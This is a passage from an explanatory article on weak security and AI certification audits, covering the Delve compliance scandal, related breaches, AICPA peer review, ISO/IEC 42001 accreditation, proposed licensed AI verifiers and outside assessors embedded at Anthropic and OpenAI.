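A few days after DeepDelver's post, attackers planted malware in LiteLLM, open-source software that companies use to connect their products to models from many developers. Software developers caught it, probably within hours. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that LiteLLM's website still advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on 25 March, and that LiteLLM had obtained both through Delve. LiteLLM's security pages offered the reports to business customers on request, according to TechInformed, a trade publication.

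So if the hospital's integrator had used LiteLLM, it could have filed LiteLLM's SOC 2 report as evidence that it had vetted a supplier. The integrator's accountant could have accepted that evidence, and the hospital would have read a clean report on the integrator. Even if all three had acted honestly, none of them would have examined LiteLLM itself.

LiteLLM left Delve, and its chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would certify again through Vanta, another compliance vendor, and find independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later confirmed that an independent auditor had validated the new report. Strike Graph connects these events to a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to help train AI models. Strike Graph competes with Delve, so its article is a lead to follow up rather than proof of how Mercor's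 attackers got in.

The breach at Vercel, a web-hosting company, is better documented. In April Vercel disclosed that hackers had entered its internal systems and seen some customer data. An employee had installed an app from Context AI, a start-up that trains AI agents, and connected it to the company's Google account, which the hackers then abused. Context AI confirmed that it had been a Delve customer and said it had since moved to Vanta and hired a different audit firm, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*.

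None of this shows that a weak audit let an attacker in. Even a thorough SOC 2 examination tests only a sample of controls, so it could have missed the weaknesses at LiteLLM and Context AI. Lovable, which makes AI coding tools, had left Delve in late 2025 and still exposed customers' chats by mistake in 2026, after dismissing earlier warnings about the problem. TechCrunch does not report that anyone at Vercel read Context AI's certificates before the employee installed the app, and if nobody did, the quality of the audit did not affect that decision.

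Doubts about the audits meant that every customer that had filed a copy of a report had to question whether it was worth anything, and a genuine report and a fabricated one can look alike to an outsider. IANS Research warns that the companies that relied on the reports may be legally liable.

### Who checks the accountants

The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, says in a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards, skipped peer review or lacked a licence. Its powers cover only accountants, so it could discipline the firms that signed the reports but not a software company that prepared them. State boards of accountancy issue the licences and can revoke them.

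The institute's routine check is peer review, in which one accounting firm examines a sample of another's work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). The reviewed firm normally chooses and pays its reviewer, which repeats the problem of audited companies choosing and paying their auditors. A new firm ordinarily has 18 months before its first review is due (Pearlman, *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*). Until then it can truthfully advertise that it has enrolled in the programme. A careless auditor could sell reports during that period and might later start again under a new name.

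A reviewer who opens a single file is also unlikely to catch copying, because a copied report looks complete until it is compared with another. In May 2026 the AICPA alerted reviewers to this risk. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that if a firm works suspiciously fast or shows other warning signs, reviewers may pull about five SOC 2 files and compare them for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. Since June, AICPA staff have planned to contact the leaders of such reviews in advance, and specialists re-examine some reviewers' conclusions.

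Reviewing five files also helps catch ordinary carelessness. If one in ten of a firm's audits were bad, a reviewer would have a 10% chance of finding a bad one by reading one random file and a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) by reading five. Unlike Gujarat's back-checkers, however, these reviewers read the accountant's records without going back to the client to repeat the tests, so comparing files won't expose false evidence that varies from file to file.

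The consequences of a bad review are also mild at first. The firm may have to revise its quality procedures or let an outsider examine its finished work. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) complains that audit firms have kept their licences despite repeated reports that their audits were meaningless. Probo sells compliance software and gains from its rivals' troubles. Secureframe, another vendor, puts the failure rate at 3.6% among enrolled firms whose results are public. Most firms in the system have no public rating, so a hospital would often find no published review of its integrator's accountant.

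The institute's ethics rules also address the relationship between auditors and vendors. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, published before DeepDelver's post, warns that accountants put their independence in question if they accept referrals from a platform that promises clients a favourable result, or agree to impossible deadlines. A vendor that sends an audit firm hundreds of clients a year matters far more to that firm than any one client. The auditor then has to please both the vendor and the client, rather than the buyer who will read the report.

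### Accreditation for AI certifiers

Accreditation bodies check the certifiers that issue ISO certificates. They examine a certifier's procedures and staff, watch some of its audits, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. They accredit certifiers for one standard at a time, so a certifier with long experience of ISO 27001 may still lack accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026, about two years after ISO published it.

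The specialised rules for AI certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, also came late. ISO issued them in 2025, after AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic had announced their certificates. Until then, accreditors judged AI certifiers mainly by the general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1. A buyer comparing a certificate from 2024 with one from 2026 should ask which rules the certifier worked under, though the early audits were not necessarily bad.

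Training auditors better would solve only part of the problem. Gujarat's auditors had the right degrees and equipment, but they reported false readings because they would have lost clients by reporting accurate ones. AI certifiers face the same pressure, and in the United States they can choose between accreditors, including ANAB and IAS. An accreditor that suspended too many certifiers might lose business to another, though the international association that manages mutual recognition among accreditors gives them some reason to keep up standards.

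### Licensed verifiers

Several American proposals would put governments in charge of approving AI auditors. In the most common version, a state sets safety outcomes and licenses *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which compete to certify AI developers against those outcomes. Fathom, the non-profit that wrote model legislation for the idea, presents the scheme in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* as a way to combine public accountability with private expertise. Developers would opt in and gain a mark that customers trust and a clearer legal position.

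Connecticut has gone furthest by enacting a pilot in spring 2026, which the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, describes in its essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court but not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would have required the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. It has not become law.

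LawAI's objection is that developers would usually still select and pay the verifier. The table sets this beside the other arrangements.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The audited firm | The audited firm | Another accounting firm, every three years |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The audited firm | The audited firm | An accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited |
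| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, seldom |
| Gujarat, reformed system | A random draw | A central fund | A second team that repeats one reading in five |
| Licensed AI verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The government that licensed them |

The risk of losing a licence may be enough to keep a verifier honest if the government inspects its work and is willing to withdraw the licence. Under Gujarat's old audit system, auditors also held a certificate that the regulator could cancel, but they lied because hardly anyone checked their work. The small number of large developers would also make verifiers more dependent on each client. If five verifiers shared ten developers, each client would bring in about half of a verifier's income. An accounting firm with 300 SOC 2 clients can much more easily afford to lose a difficult one.

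Random assignment among five verifiers would be simple, but a verifier needs time to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must first learn a client's affairs. A state could, for example, assign a verifier for three years and pay it from a levy on all developers. Developers would object to sharing secrets with a firm they had not chosen, particularly if it also worked for a competitor.

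Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* concedes that independent evaluation of AI is a young field and cannot yet supply the trust that AI needs. Verifiers would also need common tests. Without an agreed test for, say, a model's ability to help an attacker, neither a state nor a second verifier could tell whether the first verifier had been lenient.

LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that inspected carelessly would have to pay for the resulting accidents, whereas a verifier would lose only its reputation. This gives insurers a stronger incentive to inspect well, but only up to the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $50 million or $5 billion, so it has little extra reason to look for the worst dangers. Insurers also have to be willing to sell coverage, and *The Insurance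 Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, reports that they are already writing exclusions for AI. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on losses, and a federal backstop for catastrophic losses. It also wants governments to license verifiers.

Customers might demand audits without any new law. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of the most capable models. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), he suggests that large businesses may demand audits before buying AI models, and that insurers or investors might too. Fathom and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, help fund the institute and have an interest in seeing that demand grow.

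### Assessors inside the developers

Two developers have let outside researchers work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six staff of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

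OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors could learn things that a certifier on a yearly visit would miss, such as how staff respond when a test goes wrong. They are also free to publish a mixed or unfavourable finding, whereas a certificate records only success. But they are less independent than bank examiners, because a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and set the terms of access. An assessor that wants to keep its access has some reason to be tactful, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

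The effect of the publication limits depends on how the companies use them. Redacting a customer's name does readers no harm, but redacting which safeguard failed could make the report useless to them. Delay could also make a report less useful. If a developer replaced its model every three months and asked an assessor to wait that long before publishing, the hospital's integrator might read about a fault in a model it had already stopped using.

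Two of OpenAI's four assessors could check each other's work by examining the same question separately. Outsiders would learn more about the quality of the assessments from a published disagreement than from either report alone. Each assessor currently agrees its own scope with OpenAI, so this overlap would need OpenAI's consent.
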